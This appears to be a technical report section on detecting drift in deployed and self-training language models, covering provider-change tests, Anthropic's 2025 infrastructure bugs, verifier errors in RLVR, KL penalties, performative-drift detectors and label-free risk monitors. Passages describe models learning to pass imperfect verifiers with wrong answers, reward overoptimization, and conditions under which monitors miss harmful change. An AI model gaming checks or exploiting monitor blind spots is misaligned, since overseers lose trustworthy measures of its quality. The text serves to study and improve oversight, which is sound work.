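As with other drift tests, an alarm does not mean that the model has got worse. Gao and colleagues compared MMD with accuracy on coding tasks, where software can run each answer to see if it works. Across pairs of endpoints and model versions, MMD explained about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap. Some pairs had a large MMD but almost the same accuracy because both were usually wrong in different ways, for example when one wrote incorrect code and the other wrote gibberish.

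A customer also could not tell from an alarm whether quantisation had lowered a model's score slightly or by several percentage points. In Gao and colleagues' simulations, the test detected the 8-bit version of Llama 3 70B every time. Cai and colleagues measured a different 8-bit version of that model, which scored 77.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 78.2% for the original. An 8-bit version of Llama 3 8B lost more, falling from 20.4% to 15.2% on a set of mathematics problems.

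The cause of a difference may also be harmless. When Karvonen and colleagues checked five providers of Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025, three differed noticeably from the reference. Two of the three were using an older template for formatting conversations as model input, which probably explained much of the gap. Karvonen and colleagues therefore treat a high score as evidence of a different specification, not of lower quality.

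If software can check the answers, a team can replace the Hamming kernel with one that records only whether each answer is correct. The test then compares accuracy, but it needs a source of true answers and ignores every other change in the replies.

### A decline that users noticed first

In August 2025, Anthropic's Claude models began giving worse replies, and users noticed before the company had found the cause. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three infrastructure bugs that intermittently lowered quality between August and early September. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some requests went to the wrong servers, some replies contained odd characters or broken code, and the system picked lower-quality responses too often. Claude sometimes answered English prompts with Thai or Chinese characters.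 Karvonen and colleagues, one of whom works at Anthropic, describe a bug that kept the most probable tokens from being chosen.

The early warning came from users, who began complaining about Claude's performance in early August. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the problem at first looked like normal variation. The Decoder reports that Anthropic admitted the faults had gone unnoticed internally for too long. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), reports that the company had identified the causes and deployed fixes only on 12 September.

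Some users might have suspected that Anthropic had switched to a cheaper model. Willison, in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's statement that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load, and that infrastructure bugs alone were responsible. Tests on the replies could not have shown which explanation was right, because they detect a difference but not its cause.

A comparison with a trusted copy might still have detected the faults earlier, but only if the test prompts went through the same servers as customers' requests. InfoQ notes that Claude runs on three hardware platforms, so a check on one could have missed a fault on another. The faults were also intermittent, so normal replies in the sample would have made them harder to detect.

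Karvonen and colleagues simulated a similar fault in open-weight models. For 1% of tokens, the software picked at random between the two most likely tokens instead of using the model's probabilities. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average Token-DiFR score detected this from a modest number of tokens. With Qwen3-30B, the average score failed to detect it because the errors were too rare to stand out from the ordinary differences between correct set-ups. Counting only the most extreme 0.01% of scores detected the fault perfectly with 10,000 tokens.

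## How a self-training loop breaks the assumptions of drift tests

Every round of a self-training loop should change the model, so a drift test's null hypothesis of no change is false from the start.

### What one round changes

Let x be a prompt and y the model's reply (in earlier formulas y was the true answer). Write P_t(x) for the distribution of prompts in round t, and π_t(y|x) for the probability that the model after round t gives reply y to prompt x. Round 0 is the starting model. The prompts and replies of round t have the distribution

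P_t(x) π_t(y|x)

and their KL divergence from round 0 splits into two parts:

KL(round t ‖ round 0) = KL(P_t ‖ P_0) + average over round t's prompts of KL(π_t(·|x) ‖ π_0(·|x))

The first part measures how far the prompts have moved, and the second measures how far the replies to a given prompt have moved. If the team uses the same prompts every round, the first part is zero.

With fixed prompts, a test for whether the model's outputs are distributed the same way before and after training will always raise an alarm if the sample is large enough and the test can detect the change. Replies to the same prompt resemble each other, so ten replies to each of 10,000 prompts give the test less information than 100,000 independent replies, but adding prompts would make up for this. The alarm shows only that training had an effect, which the team already knew.

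Some loops also have the model write its own prompts, so its replies can change because the prompts changed or because the model answers them differently. Suppose half of the prompts in round 0 are algebra problems and half are geometry problems. The model uses a table in 40% of its algebra replies and 10% of its geometry replies, so 25% of all replies contain one. If the model later writes algebra problems 80% of the time, the share rises to 34%, although it answers each kind of problem as before. The KL divergence of the later round from round 0 is 0.19, all of it from the change in prompts.

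In the same way, a model can appear to improve by writing easier problems. The team could reweight the replies to match the original mix of prompts, as under covariate shift, but this works only while the model still writes some prompts of every kind. A safer comparison uses a set of test prompts that the team chose before round 0 and never trains on.

### Twenty rounds, one point at a time

Suppose the prompts stay fixed and one type of answer rises by one percentage point a round, from 10% to 30% of replies over 20 rounds. The table gives the true PSI with two bins, one for this type and one for all other replies.

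| Round | Share of this type | PSI against previous round | PSI against round 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 0.0011 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 15% | 0.0008 | 0.023 |
| 10 | 20% | 0.0006 | 0.081 |
| 15 | 25% | 0.0005 | 0.165 |
| 20 | 30% | 0.0005 | 0.270 |

PSI never exceeds about 0.001 when each round is compared with the previous one, which is a hundredth of the usual threshold for an investigation. It passes 0.10 in round 12 and 0.25 in round 20 when the comparison is with round 0.

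The PSI values for the 20 one-point steps sum to 0.0135, a twentieth of the 0.27 for a single 20-point step. The sum is smaller because PSI grows roughly with the square of the change.

Calibrating the threshold to the sample size doesn't fix the rolling comparison either. With 1,000 independent replies a round, the 5% critical value for PSI is 0.0077, and a test against the previous round raises an alarm in 8% to 11% of rounds. With 100,000 replies and a recalibrated threshold, it raises one in almost every round. The true PSI is the same in both cases, so the number of alarms depends mostly on how many replies the team collected.

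### The same distance for better and worse

A fixed reference makes the drift visible, but the 0.27 could mean that answers are getting better or worse. Suppose the prompts are math word problems. In one loop, the type of answer that becomes more common sets out an equation before solving it, while in another it ignores a change of units. Suppose also that the other replies are right 70% of the time in both loops.

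| Growing type of answer | Accuracy of this type | Overall accuracy, round 0 | Overall accuracy, round 20 | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets out an equation | 90% | 72% | 76% | 0.27 |
| Ignores a change of units | 10% | 64% | 52% | 0.27 |

KL divergence on these two bins is also the same in both loops, and so is MMD with a kernel that depends only on the type of answer. A person reading the replies could tell the loops apart only by working out which replies were right.

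*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a more general version of this limit. It covers training in which an automatic check, called a verifier, accepts or rejects each reply and the model learns to produce replies that pass. The verifier accepts every correct reply but may also accept wrong ones. The proof compares two imaginary training runs with the same starting model, prompts, verifier and random draws. Every accepted reply is correct in the first run, while some are wrong in the second.

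The training procedure never uses the true answers, so two runs that differ only in those answers produce the same replies, rewards and updates. A monitor that uses only this record must therefore raise the same alarms in both. Its chance of detecting accepted errors equals its false alarm rate, however much data it collects. It can do better only with outside knowledge, such as a rule that links the content of a reply to whether it is right.

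The proof covers a fixed verifier. By inference, it should also apply when the loop keeps the answer most attempts agree on, because a vote doesn't use the true answer either.

Moya and colleagues also showed the problem in a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B. The model had to replace a string of digits by given rules, and the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. They first trained the model on a mix of correct answers, wrong answers that would pass the verifier, and answers that would fail it. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. When the training also used true labels for a random quarter of the accepted answers, 95.2% of its test answers were correct.

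An error can spread because what the model tends to produce now determines what it trains on next. In the paper's simplest example, a model can give one correct reply, one wrong reply that is accepted, or one that is rejected. Training increases the share of accepted replies that are wrong if the accepted wrong reply is already more common than the correct one, and decreases it otherwise.

Correctness can also change direction during training. Moya and colleagues simulated a simple learner and varied the initial share of errors among accepted replies. Correctness improved with 10% errors and fell throughout with 50%. With 30%, it rose at first and then fell, so a labelled check in the early rounds would have been falsely reassuring.

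### Replacing the hypothesis of no change

One fix is to test whether the change exceeds a set tolerance, as in PSI monitoring. In the 20-round example, both the good loop and the bad one would exceed a tolerance of five points from round 0 after round 5, so someone must decide how much change the training should cause.

That decision is easier for behaviour the training shouldn't change, such as the language of the replies or how often the model refuses harmless requests. But Gao and colleagues found that training on one kind of text can change replies to another, so the tolerance can't be zero even for this behaviour.

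A team could instead learn how much drift to expect. It would run the loop several times from the same starting model, use true answers to confirm that the model improved in each run, and record the distance from round 0 after every round. It would then flag a new run if its distance fell outside the range recorded in these runs.

To limit false alarms over a whole run, the team could score each run by its largest deviation, in standard errors, from the average path of all the runs, including the new one. If the new run is also healthy, it is as likely as any other to have the highest score. If the team raises an alarm whenever the new run scores highest, the false alarm rate is one in 20 with 19 earlier runs and one in five with only four.

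This design is a proposal based on standard rank tests, and no experimental evidence from self-training loops supports it yet. It would be expensive, because the team needs 19 full training runs and must repeat them if it changes the model, prompts or training settings. It would also detect unusual drift rather than harmful drift. A run that improved unusually fast could set off the alarm, while a small error that spread in all 19 runs would be part of the band, so the test would miss it.

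In *SIGMA*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) define the baseline for healthy runs differently. Their monitor turns replies into embeddings and uses the logarithm of a determinant to measure how widely these spread. If the variance halves in one direction and stays the same in the others, the measure falls by ln 2, or about 0.69. They expect the measure, after correction for sample size, to stay constant across checkpoints of a healthy model.

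This again tests the hypothesis of no change, now for a single summary of the replies. Gu and colleagues interpret a sustained fall in that summary as a loss of the model's ability to represent meaning. But training a model to use one clear format could also make its replies more alike, so a fall would need investigation before anyone called it decay. Comparing the summary with its range in healthy runs would allow for normal narrowing of the replies.

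A frozen copy of the starting model helps separate the causes of drift. In each round, the team sends the current prompts to both the updated model and the frozen copy, using the same software. Suppose the share of one type of answer rises from 10% to 30% in the updated model's replies, and from 10% to 14% in the frozen copy's. Changes in the prompts or software then account for four points of the 20-point rise, and the change in the model accounts for the other 16.

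If the model writes the prompts, training also caused the four-point change, but only through the prompts. The frozen copy needs little more than storage and computing time. Comparing the model with it can't show whether the 16-point change is an improvement.

A second control could separate the effect of selecting replies from the effect of training on the model's own text. The team would train another copy of the model on randomly chosen replies. If both trained copies drifted by the same amount, selection could not explain the drift. This control is also an untested proposal.

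### The KL penalty as a drift limit

Many reinforcement learning systems already limit drift from a starting model during training. The model receives a reward for each reply, and training makes highly rewarded replies more likely. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the usual objective as

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_0)

where π is the model in training and π_0 the starting model. The coefficient β sets the price of drift. If β is zero, the objective contains no reference to the starting model.

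A penalty of this kind gives a fixed-reference limit, at least in theory. With a reward of 1 for accepted replies and 0 for others, Moya and colleagues show that idealised training from the starting model satisfies

KL ≤ (current acceptance rate − starting acceptance rate) / β

They also use a standard result, Pinsker's inequality, to limit how far the probability of any fixed set of replies can move:

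change in probability ≤ √(KL / 2)

If acceptance rises from 50% to 100% and β is 1, KL can be at most 0.5, so the share of any particular error can rise by at most 50 percentage points. But *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) describes a β of 1 as far above common values such as 0.04. At 0.04, KL could reach 12.5, and the limit on the rise would be 250 percentage points, which has no effect because a share can't rise by more than 100.

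*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) used an even smaller KL coefficient, 0.001, on tasks with checkable answers. Its main results on tasks without checkable answers used no KL term. Those are the tasks where a team would most need another limit on drift.

A small KL also has no fixed meaning for quality. When a model trains against an imperfect measure of reward, its true reward often rises at first and then falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits this curve with

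R(d) = d(a − b ln d), where d = √KL

The values of a and b depend on the amount of training data and the size of the reward model. The true reward peaks when KL equals e^(2(a/b − 1)), which is about 2.7 if a/b is 1.5 and about 7.4 if a/b is 2. A KL of 5 would be well past the peak for the first system but short of it for the second. In the 2024 paper, the same curve also fitted methods that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model.

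The training method matters as well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which generates several replies and keeps the one with the highest measured reward. As KL increased, reinforcement learning was slower than best-of-n sampling both to raise the true reward and, later, to lower it. Adding a KL penalty let the model reach a higher measured reward at a given KL but did not measurably improve the true reward.

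Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, related the useful amount of drift to the amount of human preference data. Let M be the number of comparisons in which someone chose the better of two replies, p the share of possible replies that suit a given prompt, and σ the spread of true reward among replies. In their simplified model,

gain in true reward ≤ σ √(2 × min{KL, ln(1 + 2pM)})

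Once KL exceeds the logarithm, more drift can't raise this limit. If p is 1%, that point comes at a KL of 5.3 with 10,000 comparisons and 9.9 with a million, so a hundred times as much data less than doubles the KL at which the limit stops rising.

To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model in place of human judges and trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. The best true reward rose with the square root of log M, as predicted. For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, but log M without the square root explained 99.0%. The data are much stronger evidence against growth in proportion to M than for either of these curves over the other. A loop that rewards agreement among its own attempts has no obvious value of M, so the formula doesn't give a safe KL for it.

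The penalty also makes the starting model's mistakes harder to correct. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses a version that compares only the total probabilities of good and bad answers. This version pulls the odds of a bad answer back towards their level in the starting model. If that model was wrong 40% of the time, the penalty pulls the error rate back towards 40%, whether it has fallen to 20% or risen to 60%.

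Teams can let the model move further by resetting the reference during training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that resets gave better results than a fixed penalty or one that shrank over time. It suggests the resets work by keeping the model near a good region found in the previous stage.

Resetting the reference, though, makes gradual drift hard for a monitor to detect, just as a rolling reference does. In the 20-round example, the KL measured on the two types of answer is at most 0.0005 between consecutive rounds, but 0.15 between round 20 and round 0, nearly 300 times as much. A team that resets the reference for training can still keep the starting model as a fixed reference for monitoring.

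If the model writes its own prompts, a penalty on its replies doesn't limit drift in the prompts. In the algebra example the KL penalty would be zero, because the replies to each kind of problem had not changed.

### Drift caused by predictions

Researchers had studied models that change their own data before self-training loops became common. Performative drift is drift caused by a model's predictions, as in the example of the bank's interest rates. Fybish and Susnjak describe it with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the data distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the data it brings about:

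PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) for z drawn from D(θ)

Such drift can be the purpose of a prediction. A hospital may predict an illness so that it can prevent it.

A bank doesn't know D(θ) because it can't foresee how every borrower will react. In a self-training loop, the team can sample from D(θ) by running the model and the selection step, but it lacks the correct answers to compare the samples with.

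Repeated retraining can also make the drift stop. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data that results from deploying it leaves it unchanged. *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (2025) notes that repeated retraining can converge under strict assumptions. A language model that trained on an unlimited, unfiltered sample of its own replies would be stable from the start, because no other distribution fits those replies better than its own. This holds whether its answers are right or wrong, so the absence of further drift doesn't show that the model is good.

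### The CheckerBoard detector

Ordinary drift tests can't tell performative drift, which is caused by the model's own predictions, from drift caused by outside changes. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) presents a detector for performative drift called CheckerBoard, which temporarily replaces the model's predictions with a pattern and checks whether the data change in response.

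1. Divide the range of one feature into groups and give each group a predicted class, regardless of what the model would predict. After a set number of cases, called a trial, swap the classes.
2. Compare the first and last cases of each trial. Record how the share of correctly predicted cases changed, and do the same for the wrongly predicted ones.
3. After many trials, use a Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two sets of numbers, to check whether the two sets of changes differ.

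Suppose a lender approves applicants above a certain income in one trial and those below it in the next. If approved applicants encourage similar people to apply, the approved group will grow in each trial, whether its incomes are high or low. If incomes are rising instead, the higher-income group will grow in both trials. Swapping the predictions therefore separates the lender's effect from an outside trend. In the published version, step 2 needs the true labels.

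Gower-Winter and colleagues tested the detector on artificial data with two classes and one feature. Each run had 100,000 cases, usually in trials of 1,000. Whenever a case received the prediction its source was seeking, that source became more likely to produce another case or, in some runs, less likely. The table shows how often the detector raised an alarm in two of these tests. Strength is the size of the change after each prediction.

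| Strength of performative drift | Desired predictions reduce similar cases | Desired predictions increase similar cases, one class only |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.0001 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

The detector found strong drift reliably but had no power against the weakest drift. Longer trials helped because the feedback had more time to build up. Across all the experiments, false alarm rates ranged from 0% to 20%, which the researchers call promising. But they ran each test at the 1% level, so the rate should have stayed near 2% even with one test for each class.

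Outside changes caused few extra false alarms, but sudden ones reduced the detection rate when they came more often than the trials. The detector would also give a wrong result if a cluster of cases moved from one group to the other during a trial.

The detector worked less well when it shared the data with a real model. Its detection rate for a strong feedback loop fell from 100% to 58% when a simple threshold classifier handled a quarter of cases, and to 4% when the classifier handled half. The classifier had pushed the data into a stable state, which left little drift to detect.

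ADWIN, an ordinary drift detector that monitors the features, did better than CheckerBoard with this classifier except when the drift was weakest, although it couldn't identify the cause. DDM, which monitors the error rate, detected none of the drift because the feedback didn't raise that rate and sometimes lowered it.

Gower-Winter and colleagues also added artificial feedback to three real datasets. Detection was nearly perfect on the water quality and loan data, except when the feedback was weakest. It failed on the credit card fraud data, where only 0.172% of cases were fraudulent. They had no dataset with known, naturally occurring performative drift.

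### Using these designs in a loop

A team running a self-training loop already knows that feedback exists, so a more useful measurement would be which kinds of reply spread when the selection step favours them, and how fast. The alternating design could in principle measure this. For one group of prompts, the selection step would favour replies that set out an equation, and for another it would exclude them. The groups would swap in the next round.

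Both groups train the same model, so an effect on one would spill over into the other. Gower-Winter and colleagues found a similar weakness when feedback produced new cases outside the original group.

Training two copies of the model would avoid the spillover. The team would start both from the same checkpoint, train one with equations favoured and the other with equations excluded, and test both on prompts that neither had trained on. The team could count equations without knowing the correct answers, and discard both copies afterwards to keep the experiment from affecting the main model. With the Mann–Whitney test, a result at the 1% level needs at least five pairs of copies. This adaptation is untested, and it would measure how easily a habit spreads, not whether the habit is good.

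An older method uses small random changes instead. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, add a little random noise to each published prediction and check whether it affects the next prediction for the same item. Nothing else in the system depends on the noise, so a relationship between the two must come from feedback. In the simplest case, the strength of the feedback is

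slope = Cov(next prediction, noise) / Var(noise)

A slope of 0.2 means that raising today's prediction by 1 raises the next one by 0.2. The method needs no true labels. Adding more noise makes the estimate more precise but disrupts the service more. In a pilot study based on a search engine's classifier, the method roughly recovered the shape of the feedback that the researchers had added to historical data.

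*Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) defines feedback as the difference between the prediction a system made and the one it would have made without feedback. If only the model changes in the loop, the prediction of a frozen copy of the model approximates the one without feedback.

A team could try the noise method by slightly raising or lowering the selection scores at random for each prompt, then measuring how the model's replies to that prompt changed in the next round. But Wager and colleagues note that their estimate can't recover a shift that affects every prediction equally. In a loop, training on some prompts can change the replies to all of them, and the noise method would miss an error that spread evenly across them. A comparison with a frozen copy would detect the shift but wouldn't show that it was an error.

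## Risk monitors for models that update themselves

Test-time adaptation is the closest well-studied analogue of a self-training loop. A deployed classifier adjusts some of its weights to suit each new batch of unlabelled inputs. Like a language model that trains on its own outputs, it learns from its own predictions without labels, though its inputs come from outside and it only chooses among fixed classes. Researchers have built a monitor that estimates whether the classifier's error rate has risen.

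### How a classifier adapts without labels

Many adaptation methods try to make the model more certain. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of its class probabilities:

entropy = −Σ p ln p

A prediction split 60% to 40% has an entropy of 0.67, and one split 90% to 10% has an entropy of 0.33. TENT, a standard method, adjusts the weights in the model's normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network, to lower the entropy of its predictions on each new batch. This can work because models are often more accurate when their predictions have low entropy.

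Updating a model during deployment can also make it less accurate. *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (Bar, Shaer and Romano, 2024) tested several updating methods on ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes with added noise, blur and other corruptions. At the strongest of five corruption levels, one of these methods, TENT, raised one model's average accuracy from 51.7% to 62.2% but lowered another's from 31.4% to 25.5%.

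A model that gives 100% probability to the same class for every input has zero entropy, the lowest possible value, but can be wrong on most inputs. This failure is known as collapse. In a simple example with two overlapping bell curves, Bar and colleagues started with the best possible classifier and left the data unchanged, yet minimising entropy still led the classifier to put everything in one class.

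### A lower bound on the error rate

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, designed a monitor for such models. Because the model keeps changing, they track the running risk of a sequence of models:

running risk = (1/t) Σ Rₖ(pₖ)

Here pₖ is the model after its k-th update and Rₖ(pₖ) is its risk on the data arriving at that step. The monitor should raise an alarm when the running risk exceeds the original model's risk on source data by more than a tolerance. The source data serve as the reference sample.

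The team can't calculate this risk without labels, so the monitor uses a loss proxy, a quantity that should be higher when the model is wrong. Schirmer and colleagues use the model's uncertainty, defined as 1 minus its highest class probability, and the monitor flags a case if this exceeds a threshold λ. The proxy only has to rank wrong answers above right ones, so the model's confidence doesn't have to match its accuracy.

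The error rate is then

error rate = share flagged − share flagged but right + share unflagged but wrong

Only the first term is visible in unlabelled data. The monitor drops the third term and replaces the second with its value on labelled source data:

running risk ≥ average share flagged − source share flagged but right

This holds under one assumption, which links the proxy to the loss:

average share flagged but right ≤ source share flagged but right + average share unflagged but wrong

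In the table's hypothetical example, the monitor flags 45% of cases in both streams and calculates a lower bound of 45% − 5%, or 40%.

| | Flagged and wrong | Flagged but right | Unflagged but wrong | True error rate | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source data | 15% | 5% | 5% | 20% | 15% |
| Stream A | 33% | 12% | 9% | 42% | 40% |
| Stream B | 19% | 26% | 3% | 22% | 40% |

In stream A, 12% is less than 5% + 9%, so the assumption holds, and the bound is correct. In stream B, the model has become less confident about many images that it still classifies correctly. Because 26% is more than 5% + 3%, the assumption fails, and the bound is far above the true error rate. The flagged share of the unlabelled data is the same in both streams.

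The alarm uses the same rule as for labelled data, but with a confidence sequence around the new lower bound. With 1,000 source labels and a 2.5% chance of error, Hoeffding's inequality puts the upper bound on source risk at 24.3%. Adding a five-point tolerance sets the alarm level at 29.3%. Stream A would correctly set off the alarm once there was enough data, and stream B would set it off falsely.

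The method also covers losses that can take any value within a fixed range. For these losses, it counts a loss as high if it exceeds a second threshold, τ, and multiplies the lower bound by τ. If τ is 0.5, the bound halves and alarms come later. Schirmer and colleagues recover some of the lost detection power by testing whether high losses have become more common, instead of testing the average loss.

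### Resetting the threshold after every update

A fixed threshold would soon stop working, because methods such as TENT make the model more confident. Suppose an update halves every uncertainty score without changing any predicted class. An image that scored 0.5 now scores 0.25, so a threshold of 0.4 no longer flags it. The estimated error rate falls even though the model makes the same mistakes.

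Schirmer and colleagues therefore choose a new threshold after every update. They run the updated model on the same 1,000 labelled source examples and take the threshold with the highest F1 score:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of wrong answers the monitor flags, FP is the number of right answers it flags, and FN is the number of wrong answers it misses. For the source data in the table, these are 150, 50 and 50, which gives an F1 of 0.75. If an update halves all the scores, the best threshold halves too, so the monitor flags the same images as before.

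Because the labelled examples come from the source distribution, resetting the threshold corrects for changes in the model but not for changes in the inputs. If the model makes confident errors on a new kind of image, the source examples will not reveal them.

The reset also takes a lot of computation. With batches of 32 images, running the model on 1,000 examples after every batch requires about 31 times as many predictions as the batch itself. Schirmer and colleagues suggest resetting less often. They also tried using 100 examples and report little effect on either bound, apart from a slight delay when the shift was gradual. The small effect on the upper bound is surprising, because Hoeffding's inequality adds 13.6 percentage points to the measured source risk with 100 examples and only 4.3 with 1,000.

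### What the monitor detected

In the first experiment, Schirmer and colleagues gradually added noise to ImageNet photographs. They monitored the error rate and a squared loss on the class probabilities for two models, one fixed and one that adapted with TENT. Adaptation delayed the point at which the risk became too high. The label-free lower bound stayed close to one calculated with true labels, so the missing labels delayed detection only modestly.

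By comparison, a naive monitor that treats the average uncertainty as the average loss detected the rise in only one of the four cases. For the error rate, this is the same as estimating accuracy from average confidence, which overestimates accuracy when a model is overconfident.

Next, they monitored the error rate of four adaptation methods on four image streams, with a tolerance of five percentage points and a false alarm limit of 20%.

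| Images | True running risk | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered ImageNet photographs | Within the limit | None |
| ImageNet, strongest noise | Above the limit at once | Within 25 batches for every method |
| School portraits from later decades than the training data | Above the limit | Similar to the strongest noise |
| Satellite images from later years than the training data | Rose, but stayed within the limit | None |

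Twenty-five batches contain 800 images. The naive monitor missed the rise on the school portraits with every method and raised a false alarm on the unaltered photographs with one method.

Schirmer and colleagues had labels for these streams, so they could check the assumption. It held at most steps for the adapted models, with small violations early in the satellite stream. Under the strongest noise, it failed throughout for the unadapted model, whose threshold stays fixed because the model is never updated.

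The monitor also did worse in Zhang and colleagues' noise experiment, where it ran without true labels and never raised an alarm. But they used it on a fixed model, where the reset has nothing to correct.

### The induced collapse

To cause a collapse, Schirmer and colleagues gave TENT a learning rate of 0.1, which makes each update very large. They used the mildest noise and raised the tolerance to 20 percentage points so that the noise alone would not set off the alarm. After a few updates, the model put every image in the same class. The error rate jumped, and the monitor raised an alarm shortly afterwards. With a suitable learning rate, the predictions stayed varied and the monitor raised no alarm.

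A monitor based on uncertainty can detect a model that has become certain of one answer, probably because of the threshold reset. A collapsed model also gets almost all the labelled source examples wrong. If it gets 999 of the 1,000 wrong, flagging every example gives an F1 of 0.9995, so the threshold falls until the monitor flags nearly everything, including the new images.

If so, detection depended mostly on the labels, and the team could have found the collapse by measuring accuracy on the 1,000 labeled examples. The proxy is more useful when a model still does well on source data but badly on new inputs.

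### When uncertainty is the wrong proxy

The monitor failed with two methods, T3A and STAD, that adapt only the model's last layer. This layer holds one prototype per class, a list of numbers that the model compares with its internal description of an image. Both methods rescale the prototypes to a standard length at every step. Early in adaptation, this made the uncertainty scores so similar that no threshold separated right answers from wrong ones. The lower bound became too loose to trigger an alarm, even under severe noise.

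Schirmer and colleagues replaced uncertainty with the squared distance from an image's internal description to the nearest prototype. Rescaling affects this distance less, and the bounds became tighter for both methods. They also tried an energy score, commonly used to detect unfamiliar inputs, with the other adaptation methods. Its bounds were valid but looser than those from uncertainty, probably because the model doesn't get every unfamiliar input wrong.

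The failure did not visibly change the bound, so the team needed labelled test data to find it. A new update rule may therefore need a new proxy.

### Two related monitors

The lower bound builds on a monitor that Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) designed for fixed models in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*. They train a second model to predict the first model's errors, then flag cases with a high predicted error. They use labelled data to choose the thresholds that catch the most high-error cases while keeping false flags below 20% of all flags.

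The second model, which predicts the first model's errors, can be quite inaccurate because it only has to identify the groups on which the first model does badly. In tests on tabular data, these error predictors explained less than 30% of the variation in errors but still caught between 40% and 90% of high-error cases after a shift. False flags almost always stayed below 25%.

Amoukou and colleagues make a stricter assumption, that the share of cases the monitor flags even though the model is right never exceeds its source value. Stream A would violate this assumption because its share is 12%, compared with 5% in the source data. Schirmer and colleagues relax the assumption by also counting the errors that the monitor misses, since these offset false flags.

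In the most realistic test, Amoukou and colleagues trained a model to predict income in each US state and applied it to other states and years. The earlier monitor detected 48% of harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false. A version that averaged the predicted errors detected only 1% of harmful shifts.

When Schirmer and colleagues applied this monitor to adapting models, it missed the strongest ImageNet noise in three of five cases, and its assumption failed in nearly all their tests. They used uncertainty in place of the learned error predictor, so they did not test the full original method.

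Bar and colleagues test for a change in entropy instead. They convert each new entropy value to its rank u among source values, from 0 to 1. If nothing has changed, u averages 0.5. They bet against this, as in the construction of a confidence sequence, and after each case multiply the gambler's money by

1 + ε(u − 0.5)

where ε, chosen from earlier cases, sets the size and direction of the bet. If ε is 1 and u is 0.8 every time, a starting dollar grows by 30% per case and passes 20 dollars, the threshold for a 5% false alarm rate, after 12 cases.

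The method then uses the bet to adapt the model. With ε at 1, a case at the 80th percentile of source entropy gets a target at the 72nd, and training moves the case's entropy towards that target. This aims to restore the source distribution of entropy instead of minimising entropy. On the strongest ImageNet-C corruptions, accuracy was 67.4%, compared with 64.1% for the best entropy-minimising method. The model hardly changed on unaltered images.

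As a monitor, however, the bet detects a change in entropy whether or not accuracy has fallen. Bar and colleagues note that a change in how common each class is could trigger it unnecessarily. Their adaptation also pushes entropy back to normal, so the evidence of a shift fades even if the model still makes more mistakes than before.

### Keeping labelled problems outside the loop

Schirmer and colleagues tested only image classifiers. To use their monitor in a language model loop, a team would need labelled examples that the model never trains on, such as 1,000 maths problems with known answers. The team would also have to keep these examples out of prompt generation, since a model trained on close copies could improve on them without improving on other problems. Resetting the threshold once a round would take little compute compared with training.

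The labelled set gives this monitor information that the loop's own record lacks, so the earlier proof about monitors that use only that record doesn't apply.

If the labelled problems are a random sample of the prompts that matter, the team doesn't need the proxy, because it can measure the model's accuracy on them after each round. With 1,000 problems and an accuracy of 64%, the 95% margin of error is about three percentage points. The proxy could help if the model writes its own prompts and these move away from the labelled set, but the assumption behind the proxy would then have to hold on problems for which nobody has the answers.

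### Choosing a loss and an average

Scoring answers as right or wrong gives a bounded loss, so maths problems and multiple-choice questions easily meet the second condition. A grade from 0 to 10 can also be rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. For open-ended replies, someone must first decide what counts as a good reply. If the loop's own grader supplies the score, the monitor will estimate how often the grader gives a low score, which may not match how often the replies are bad.

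The running average also delays alarms, as it does in monitors with true labels. In the earlier example, replies that ignore a change of units spread over 20 rounds, and the error rate rises steadily from 36% to 48%. The error rate is more than five points above its starting level from round 9, but the running average doesn't rise that far until round 16. A team that will deploy only the final model should test the latest round separately and correct for the repeated testing.

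### Ranking errors after training has rewarded confidence

The third condition is the hardest to meet because some loops train the model to raise the same quantity the monitor uses. *Self-Training Large Language Models with Confident Reasoning* (2025), for example, rewards reasoning in which the model has high confidence. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) studied rewards that come from the model itself and found that they all amplify its existing preferences. This helped while confidence matched correctness, but every method eventually collapsed, whatever the training settings.

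Resetting the threshold can correct for higher confidence only if the model still generally ranks its right answers above its wrong ones by confidence. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, measured confidence and ranking separately over five rounds of self-training on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. Accuracy and overall ranking hardly changed, but the model's confidence rose and its most confident answers became less reliable.

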